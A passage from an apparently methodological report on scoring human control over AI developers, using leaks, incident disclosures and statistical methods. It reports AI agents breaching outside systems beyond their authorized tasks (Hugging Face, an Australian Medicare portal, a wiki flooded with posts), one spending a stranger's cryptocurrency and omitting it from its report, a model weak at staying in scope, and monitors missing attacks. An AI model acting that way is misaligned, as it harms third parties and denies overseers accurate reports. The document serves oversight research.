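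The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors and former staff, but it works through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably would not help an engineer in San Francisco.

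The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action since its referral to a Senate committee. The bill would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including when they report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. It would not pay rewards, so an employee with valuable equity could still lose a lot by reporting.

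In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argues that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from taking concerns to the federal government. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

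The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. A subpoena or public hearing could give coders more evidence than the bill would, because Congress can publish what it learns.

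The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on Kokotajlo, helps insiders before they decide whether to speak. Through its Third Opinion service, employees can anonymously ask independent experts whether a concern is serious, without revealing confidential information. Coders do not see these questions, but they may benefit later if the advice leads to more precise disclosures. The organization also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

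SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who speak to officials or to someone inside the company. Neither was written to protect an employee who talks to a journalist or to an expert coder. The EU directive protects public disclosure, but only under certain conditions, such as when an earlier report to the authorities led to no appropriate action. Better whistleblower laws may therefore give governments much more new information than they give coders, who will continue to depend on the press.

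### Grading the source and the information separately

Coders need a standard way to record how far they trust a leak before it affects a score. Intelligence services have long used the Admiralty system, in which an analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
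| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter and the number need not match. An engineer with an excellent record may pass on an unlikely rumor about another department, and that report would be a B4. A stranger's anonymous post could become an F1 if the company's logs later confirm it. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot tell. An index must not turn the grades into numbers and average them, because an unknown source would then count as worse than a known liar.

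People who use the system tend to give a source and its claim matching grades, such as B2 or C3, because a trusted source makes a claim sound more likely. An index could counter this by having one coder grade the source before seeing the claim, while another grades the claim without knowing who made it.

Newspapers often withhold their informants' names, so coders can't judge the informants directly. Coders can grade the newspaper instead, since its editors usually know who the informant is and have a reputation to protect. If the article doesn't indicate how the informant learned something, the coder should be more reluctant to give the information a 2.

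### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. The Reuters story published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* does not name a source for the researchers' role or for the planned October launch. It does name Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Journal that the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people want it to do.

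Since the Journal had already spoken to Jain, its report was never entirely anonymous. But many leaks never get an official comment, so we first grade this one as if Jain had said nothing.

On that basis the whole story would be a B3. The Journal is usually reliable and the claims were possible, but nothing confirmed them. There was also some reason to doubt them. OpenAI had called the previous model its most aligned in *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September. In a new test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face, that model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. A coder might therefore not have expected the next version to exceed its limits.

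*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed later that day that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model was weak at staying within scope and authorization, and at telling the user what work it had done. These statements raise only some of the grades.

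| Claim | The Journal's report without Jain | With OpenAI's statements | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | B3 | B1 | The company confirmed its own decision |
| The model fell short in tests of scope and of reporting its work | B3 | B2 | Jain said so on the record, but outsiders have not seen the results |
| Researchers' concerns led to the decision | B3 | B3 | The claim still has no named source |

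The letter stays at B even though the source is now a company official, because Jain had direct knowledge and the admission was awkward for OpenAI just before its developer conference. If the same official had told reporters that the model was perfectly safe, a coder might reasonably have given a C.

Raising the test results to a 1 because many outlets carried them would be a mistake. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays the New York Times, and most other coverage relays the Journal. What outsiders know about the results seems to come from OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them. A coder can't tell whether the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0% was one of them, or whether the new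 model overstepped in 1% of cases or 40%.

Headlines also differed on whether the decision was final. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggest a delay, while in Moon's headline OpenAI cancels the release. Coders should use the wording closest to the company's own, which here is that OpenAI would not release the model. The company has since announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

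The confirmed facts have a modest effect on a human control score. OpenAI's published documents did not show whether anyone had ever stopped a deployment because of safety concerns. Coders now have an example, though only for a public release. The case also counts in OpenAI's favor when coders score whether a company learns of failures, because staff found the behavior before customers did. As with the test results in system cards, coders should not lower the company's score because the model was deceptive.

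The example indicator does not change, because nothing OpenAI confirmed shows whether its own staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra or how closely they reviewed its work. Jain said that safety matters both inside the company and at release, but that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, so the bar for internal use could be lower. OpenAI knows whether its staff still use the model, so a coder who asks and gets no answer should enter "withheld".

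### Why some companies leak more than others

A leak requires somebody who knows about a problem, is willing to talk, and can find a person who will listen. Large companies with many dissenters and a lot of press attention are more likely to have such a person. A company without leaks may be well run, or it may have a small, loyal or frightened staff.

Suppose two companies each have 20 serious lapses in a year. At the larger company, ten people know about each lapse, and each of them has a 2% chance of telling a reporter. At the smaller one, three people know about each lapse, and they are more afraid, so each has a 0.5% chance. If everyone decides independently, the larger company can expect three or four of its lapses to leak, while the smaller company has a 74% chance of no leaks at all. A coder who counted leaks would probably rank the smaller company higher, although both had the same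 number of lapses.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that all three establish one. Their employees are probably less likely than engineers in San Francisco to know an American technology reporter. If an index deducted points for every leak, it would tend to rank Chinese developers above American ones because less is known about them. It could also reward companies for keeping their staff quiet. The Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thinks Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that limits what people may say about the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. If such enforcement deters others, Meta will have fewer leaks without gaining more control over its AI.

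Leaks are also a biased sample of what happens within a single company, because people rarely contact reporters to say that colleagues reviewed code properly. Leaked evidence will therefore tend to lower scores, especially for the companies that reporters cover most closely. The bias also changes over time. Press interest in AI safety rose sharply in 2026, so a developer could appear to lose control of its AI between 2024 and 2026 only because more journalists were asking about it.

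Ignoring leaks would remove this bias, but it would discard some of the only evidence on actual practice. The index should instead let a leak affect only the indicator, developer and year it describes, and never score the number of leaks. It should also publish what each score would be without leaked evidence. Suppose OpenAI gets a 2 on an indicator because of a leak and would otherwise get a 3, while DeepSeek gets a 3 with no leaks. The index should then mark the two companies as impossible to rank on that indicator.

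### Objections to using leaks

People who leak may have a grudge or something to gain. Employers can also allege a grudge to discredit a fair complaint, and outsiders often can't tell which has happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A coder can use what such a person reports without settling that dispute, because a bitter former employee can still be right that, for example, nobody read the logs. Coders should look for corroboration when a source may have a motive to lie, and lower the source's letter grade if the person has distorted facts before. They should apply the same standard to companies, since an anonymous "person familiar with the matter" may work in the company's press office.

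An insider's partial view is harder to correct, because the person may sincerely believe that every team works like theirs. Coders should record which team and period an account covers, and treat accounts from two people on the same team as evidence about that team only. They should also put the claim to the company. If an insider reports 12 unreviewed changes, and the company replies that these were 12 out of 30,000 and offers to show an auditor the count, coders now have the total that the insider's account lacked.

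Anyone can now use AI to fake a convincing memo or screenshot of an internal chat, so a document of unknown origin should start as an F6 and leave the score unchanged. Coders can raise the grade if a newspaper explains how it verified the document, if the document contains details that later prove correct, or if the company acknowledges it. In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged draft legislation that it had not made public, after Politico reported on it. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic defended the bill as a set of proposals it had been advocating since June. This established that the proposal was real, but a genuine document can still contain false claims, so coders should grade a document's contents separately from its authenticity.

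All of these objections call for corroboration, and an index could adopt the following rules before its coders see any leaks:

1. Information graded 1 or 2 may change a score. Information graded 3 may lower a coder's confidence rating and prompt a question to the company, but it leaves the score alone.
2. Corroboration must have a separate origin. This can be another person with their own access, a verified document, or an admission by the company. Ten articles based on one interview count as one source.
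3. Coders grade each claim in a story separately, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.
4. The company gets a chance to respond before publication, unless the question itself would expose the source. A denial without records does not cancel a well-corroborated claim.

The last rule has an exception because sources can lose their jobs, their equity or a lawsuit. Removing a name may not be enough to protect them. If only four people attended a meeting, a note describing it narrows the search to them. Coders should publish the score and the type of evidence, such as "employee account, B2", and leave out dates, job titles and quotations that could identify someone. This makes the score harder for outsiders to check, but a second coder with access to the same material can review it. If even the score would point to one person, the index should leave the indicator blank.

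Coders also take risks. A company could sue someone who holds its trade secrets, or ask a court to make them hand over their notes. Index staff should therefore not solicit leaks or store confidential files. They can direct potential sources to a lawyer or to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and rely on material that a newspaper, court or public authority has already published. They will miss some evidence this way, but newspapers have lawyers and experience in protecting sources, which a small academic project usually lacks.

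V-Dem keeps the identities of its country experts confidential, and a human control index should offer its coders the same protection. Some will depend on AI companies for research grants or access to models and may hesitate to give a low score under their own name. But so few people are qualified that a company might still guess who wrote a distinctive comment, so the index's staff should edit the comments before publishing them.

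## How the hidden incidents of 2026 became known

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered, or tried to enter, outside computer systems without permission while working for the companies that built them. Outsiders usually found out weeks or months later. For each case, coders can compare the date it happened with the date they could first have known about it.

### Who revealed what

The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the main part of the attack between 8 and 13 July. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI,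 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found the link to the breach a day later, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

In a later statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI stressed that it had gone public "the very next day". That is true counting from when staff found the link. By then, twelve days had passed since the attack began, and the victim's notice had been public for four days.

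In the Australian case, the victim does not seem to have noticed the breach. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

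Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September. In Australian time, OpenAI's email reached the government 83 days after the breach. Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, but that is the American date, and counting from it gives 84 days. One day hardly matters here, but it could decide whether a company met a 72-hour reporting deadline.

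The New York Times revealed three more attempts by OpenAI's agents to breach outside targets. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, lists the targets as a University of New Mexico library on 25 and 26 May, the public data site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. All three attempts apparently failed. Information Age reports that the agent tried the Institute before it turned to the Medicare portal, so either there were two attempts on the Institute or one of the dates is wrong.

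On 4 September an outside team led by the Nightingale Collective reported another case, in which AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

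OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. It had considered the wiki episode a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and similar to others it had already described. How a company classifies an event can therefore determine whether outsiders hear of it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events.

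Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google and Meta had cases in tests by the security firm Irregular. Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents "months after the fact", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. "Months" is too vague to calculate the delay, but a coder could ask both the developers and Irregular for the dates, because an outside tester presumably keeps its own records.

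On 16 September OpenAI published six older incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In the October case, a model uploaded a data file to a public website so that it could cite the file in its answer. Going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI seems to have discovered the upload on 25 May 2026, 114 days before it published the case.

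| Case | Event | Developer knew | Authority told | Public learned | First revealer | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Victim | 8; 13 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Government | 96 |
| New Mexico library and Data USA (OpenAI) | 25–28 May | – | – | By 24 September | Press | About 120 |
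| German wiki (OpenAI) | – | Weeks before publication | – | 4 September | Outside researchers | – |
| Misconfigured evaluations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Developer | 91–120 |
| File upload (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 25 May | – | 16 September | Developer | 320–350 |

A dash means that no firm date turned up.

Hugging Face was by far the fastest source, but victims can only reveal what they notice. In less noticeable cases, outsiders often had to wait until the developer had searched its logs and decided to tell somebody. Governments may also prefer to delay disclosure. The Australian emails show that the security chief of Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

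Of the 96 days in the Medicare case, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and another 13 before the public heard. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first period matters most for a human control score, because nobody at the company knew then what its agent had done. The other two mostly concern OpenAI's openness, although an authority that hears late has less chance to limit any damage.

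### Cases that surfaced later

In late September, OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized agent activity. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) adds that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the search to take months.

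In October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) described a model that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. A company that learns of failures mainly from its agents' own reports would have missed this incident.

Two cases cannot count toward any developer's score unless someone establishes whose agent was involved. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly gained access to personal data, and Spain's data protection agency is investigating. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).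 If criminals were directing that agent, a coder can learn little from the attacks about how well its developer controls its own systems.

The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of such incidents. On 30 October, it listed 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger can't include cases that are still hidden. For example, it could include incidents from August 2026 only if they became public within 60 to 90 days. The exact model and version were available for only 12% of the cases, so a coder often could not tell whether an agent ran on an internal or public model.

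### What a coder would have scored on 30 June

Suppose an index had closed its books for the first half of 2026 on 30 June. One indicator on the fourth part of control, learning of failures, might ask how a developer's staff usually found out about unauthorized actions by its agents:

0. From outsiders, or never.
1. By themselves, after more than a month.
2. By themselves, within a month.
3. By themselves, within a week.
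4. By themselves, within a day.

A coder scoring OpenAI on that day had the company's description of how it monitors its coding agents, but knew of none of the cases in the table above. A 3 with low confidence would have been reasonable. But OpenAI had discovered the October upload five weeks earlier, so the correct code for it was "withheld". The Medicare breach was 11 days old and apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed it, so even a completely candid company could not have reported it, and the correct code was "unknown".

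Back-coding means revising the score of a past period when new evidence about that period appears. The table shows how it might have changed OpenAI's score for January to June. The scores and confidence ratings are illustrative.

| Date of version | New evidence | Score | Confidence (1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | OpenAI's description of its monitoring | 3 | 30 |
| 31 July | The Hugging Face breach, which happened after the period but shows that the monitors could miss a large attack for days | 3 | 15 |
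| 30 September | The Medicare breach; the October upload; activity from May onward that led up to the Hugging Face breach | 1 | 70 |
| 31 December | Australian documents confirming when OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach | 1 | 80 |

The score drops by two points, although OpenAI's conduct in those six months is the same. Anthropic's score might also fall, depending on when its staff noticed the breaches that began in April. The disclosure on 30 July shows only that they had noticed by then.

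The Medicare breach also rules out a score of 4 for OpenAI on the example indicator, since evidently nobody had reviewed the agent's actions beforehand, but it does not help a coder choose among the lower scores. OpenAI said its six September reports did not indicate how often such behavior occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

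Back-coding can be unfair to the companies that search their logs most thoroughly. OpenAI went through billions of runs and found its own failures, while a competitor that never looked would keep its score of 3. The index should therefore show next to each score whether the developer has searched its old logs, and for which months.

### Dated versions

Accounts of a single incident can change for months. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes how Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets, then added findings about customers' content on 27 July. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and, on 30 July, which outside parties were involved. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) added an update to its original notice. The next day, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's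 agents had also accessed four other services. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its agents' efforts to evade safeguards had been "more sprawling" than the company had previously disclosed.

Independent investigations can have gaps too. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity behind the breach began in May. A coder who relied only on their analysis would have no reason to change the score for the first half of the year.

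An index could handle all this with five rules.

1. Every release carries a date, and old releases stay available. Anyone who cites a score gives both the period it covers and the date of the release.
2. Coders assign evidence to the period in which the events took place, whenever the news appeared. They record when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, when an authority heard and when the public heard, all in one time zone. The October upload counts toward learning of failures in both 2025 and 2026, because OpenAI overlooked it in both years.
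3. Coders reopen past scores twice a year for five years. Between those dates they correct only clerical errors.
4. Each change comes with a reason, which is new evidence, a coder's mistake or a new wording of the scale. If the wording changes, coders re-score all earlier periods or start a new series.
5. Comparisons over time use scores of the same age. The score for 2026 as it stood at the end of 2027 belongs next to the score for 2027 as it stands at the end of 2028.

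Without the last rule, the most recent year will tend to look best, because fewer of its incidents have surfaced. Economists have a similar problem with growth figures, which statistical offices revise for years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps the earlier versions so that researchers can see what people knew at the time.

Frequent revisions may annoy users, and a company whose score falls will ask why anyone should trust the new score. The best response is to point to the log of reasons. Revisions can also help a company, for instance if an investigation finds that its staff stopped an agent sooner than the first reports suggested.

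### Why more known incidents need not mean less control

A company can find more incidents even as fewer occur, so a simple count, which would show human control collapsing in 2026, can be misleading. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents in one year and finds 10 of them, then has 50 the next year and finds 30. The known cases have tripled even though the real number has halved, because the company now finds 60% of its incidents instead of 10%.

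OpenAI changed its reporting standard in the middle of the period. Under the framework it published on 16 September, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If OpenAI follows the framework, it will probably report more incidents in 2027 than in 2025, even if its agents behave no worse.

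The total also depends on whether the July attack counts as one incident or the four other services count separately, which would make five.

Some of the increase may be real. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked enough security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

Human rights scholars have argued about the same problem for more than a decade. They score countries on torture, political killings and similar abuses by reading the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Average scores hardly improved over several decades, even though many dictatorships had fallen. Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink warned in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013) that better information could be part of the reason. The reports had become longer and more detailed, so a coder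 who applied the same scale every year could give a country a worse score even if its government had become less abusive.

Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, proposed a statistical remedy. His model treats a country's true respect for human rights in a given year as a hidden quantity, θ, which the various published scores reflect imperfectly. In simplified form, the chance that a country gets a score of k or lower is

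P(score ≤ k) = F(α − βθ)

where F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, β is how strongly the score depends on θ, and α is how strict the standard is. Fariss let α change from year to year for scores based on the yearly reports. If β and θ are both 1 and F is the logistic function, raising α from 0 to 1 increases the chance of a low score from 27% to 50%, without any change in the country.

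To tell a stricter standard from worse behavior, Fariss used records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers correct as new evidence comes in, and held α constant for them. If those records show fewer such events while the report-based scores stay flat, the model estimates that the monitors have become stricter. With this adjustment, Fariss found that respect for human rights had improved.

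David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the data on rare mass killings were driving the result. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model still produced the same improving trend. When they relaxed the assumptions so that all the indicators could affect the result in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his conclusion in a reply the following year. The objection shows how much the result depends on which records the model treats as fixed, though it does not prove that monitors' standards stayed the same.

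For AI, the closest equivalent to the mass killings would be large breaches that victims discover themselves, like the one at Hugging Face. There are only a handful of these, and victims are probably getting better at noticing them. The objection to Fariss would also be stronger here, because a coder can infer almost nothing from the number of large breaches about, for example, whether engineers review their agents' code. An index should not attempt this correction yet. It can mark September 2026 as a break in OpenAI's series and avoid drawing a trend line across it.

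An auditor could get better evidence on the trend by drawing 10,000 agent runs at random from a company's logs each year and searching them all with the same method. When the auditor gets a better search tool, they would need to search the old samples again with it. If they then find 40 unauthorized actions in the 2026 sample and 20 in the 2027 sample, the rate has probably fallen, however many incidents made the news. The company would have to keep its logs and give the auditor access to them.

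### Incidents that nobody has found

The known cases do not show how many others remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, may seem to offer an estimate. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Applied to incidents, the two catches would be two lists, such as cases that developers disclosed and cases that the press uncovered. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

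N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 20 cases on the developers' list, 10 on the press list and 5 on both, the estimated total is 40. The two lists contain 25 different cases, so 15 would still be hidden.

This method works only if appearing on one list does not affect a case's chance of appearing on the other. Suppose developers read the newspapers and confirm the five cases that only the press had found. Their list grows to 25, and all 10 press cases are now on both lists. The estimated total becomes 25 × 10 / 10 = 25, so there seem to be no hidden cases, although the same 15 are still hidden.

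Some of the 2026 disclosures led to others. The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI to review its old runs, the review turned up the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's email about it led to Albanese's announcement. The Medicare breach would appear in both a list of developers' findings and a list of governments' announcements, but the government announced it only because OpenAI had found it. Similarly, OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode after researchers had published it.

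Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If reporters lose interest in cases a company has already announced, the overlap shrinks. With one shared case instead of five, the formula gives 200.

Differences in severity also make the estimate too low, even when the sources never influence each other. Everyone tends to notice a spectacular breach, but they may all miss a brief visit to an obscure server, so the lists overlap heavily on the spectacular cases. If a company kept no logs of some of its agents' work, incidents in that work may have no chance of appearing on any list.

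With a third list, statisticians can estimate the dependence between each pair of lists. They must still assume no additional dependence among all three, and they need far more cases than an index would have for a single developer.

Companies could learn more about what they miss by planting harmless test incidents. If the monitors catch 30 of 50 test incidents, they detect 60%, so if they caught 12 real incidents that year, about 20 probably took place. This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones, but staff can only plant the kinds of incident they have already thought of.

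## What a developer's silence does and does not show

A coder who read everything that companies, regulators, employees and victims have made public would still have to leave many indicators blank. One coder might infer from a blank that the developer has something to hide and give it a low score, while another might ignore the blank and score the developer on the remaining indicators. Both are assuming something about why the information is missing, and statisticians have studied such assumptions for fifty years.

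### Three ways for information to go missing

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the cause of a gap in the data. Textbooks now use a three-case classification that goes back to this paper. The chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the cases with a weighing scale, and each is easy to imagine for an AI developer.

- Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a gap, as when the scale's batteries run out. A software fault might delete every twentieth answer to a questionnaire. Coders would have fewer answers, but the remaining ones would still be representative.
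- Data are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can see. The scale may fail more often on a soft surface, and the analyst knows which surface each object stood on. Similarly, small developers may skip more questions because they have no policy staff. If size explains all of the difference, the small developers that answered are a fair guide to those that didn't.
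- Data are missing not at random if, even after allowing for everything the analyst can see, the chance of a gap still depends on the missing value. The scale may fail more often under heavy objects. A developer whose engineers read 10% of agents' changes may keep the figure private because it is so low, and would have published it at 95%.

Companies probably do not withhold figures on human control at random, because they can look at a figure before deciding whether to publish it. But some companies' lawyers may, without seeing the figures, forbid any statement about internal use. The resulting gaps may be unrelated to how good the company's control is.

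Coders can't tell from the published figures why other developers are silent, because those figures are the same whatever the reason. Suppose six of ten developers publish the share of their agents' changes that people read, and their average is 80%. If the other four are silent for unrelated reasons, their average is probably about 80% too. If they are silent because their figures are embarrassing, their average might be 30%, which would bring the average for all ten down to 60%.

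Carpenter and Smuk, in *Missing data*, recommend checking whether known characteristics, such as a company's size, predict where the gaps are. This gives useful clues, but they stress that it can never definitively show whether data are missing "at random" or "not at random", because that would require the missing values. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because for any model in which the gaps depend on the unseen values, there is another in which they don't that fits the observed data equally well.

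The chapter with the weighing scale suggests learning more about the causes of the gaps and testing how much the results change under different assumptions. To learn about the causes, coders could list the items that developers withheld and record what later comes out. If 20 of those items became public and were mostly worse than the figures that companies had volunteered, coders would have some evidence that developers withhold bad news, but it would be weak because leaks tend to reveal bad news anyway. An auditor who checked a random sample of the withheld items could provide a much better test.

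### Why silence could mean the worst

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that would make every blank easy to interpret. They were writing about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality. Economists already knew that such a market can break down, because buyers won't pay for quality they can't recognize. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* calls it surprising that the sellers' advantage need not cause any difficulty, provided that sellers can't lie and disclosure costs them nothing.

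The argument also applies to AI developers. In a simple case, five developers have true scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the example indicator. Each knows its own score and wants to look as good as possible to readers. Readers know that each score belongs to one developer, but not which one.

1. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average, 2, for every company. The company with a 4 can do better, so it publishes.
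2. The four silent companies now have an average of 1.5, so the company with a 3 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining three is 1, and the company with a 2 publishes.
4. That leaves an average of 0.5, so even the company with a 1 is better off publishing.
5. Only the company with a 0 is still silent, and readers can work out why.

Economists call this process unraveling. It hasn't happened among AI developers. Hardly any of them publish how much of their agents' work people review, and they can't all be the worst, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. If unraveling did work, a coder could enter a 0 for every blank, and nobody would need a law to make companies disclose.

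### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure usually has drawbacks. Suppose that publishing is as bad for each of the five companies as losing 1.25 points of its score. The company with a 4 still publishes, because 2.75 is better than the average of 2 that readers would assume if it stayed silent. The company with a 3 also publishes, because 1.75 is better than 1.5, the average of the remaining four. The company with a 2 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 0.75, while readers would assume the remaining average of 1 if it didn't publish. Readers then know only that a silent company has a 2 or less.

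The need for confidentiality is a better excuse for AI developers to withhold evidence than to withhold an answer. Picking one of the five answers would reveal little, so if a developer refuses to do even that, confidentiality probably isn't the only reason.

The argument also requires readers to know that the company has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release even information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. One reason is that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager has any information to release.

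To see how this stops the unraveling, suppose there are ten developers, two at each level from 0 to 4, and only one in each pair has measured how much of its agents' work people review. The five that haven't measured it have nothing to publish. If the developers that measured a 0 and a 1 also stay silent, the seven silent developers average 11/7, or about 1.6. A developer that measured a 2 does better by publishing, but the one that measured a 1 does better by staying silent, because readers can't distinguish it from developers that don't know their own level.

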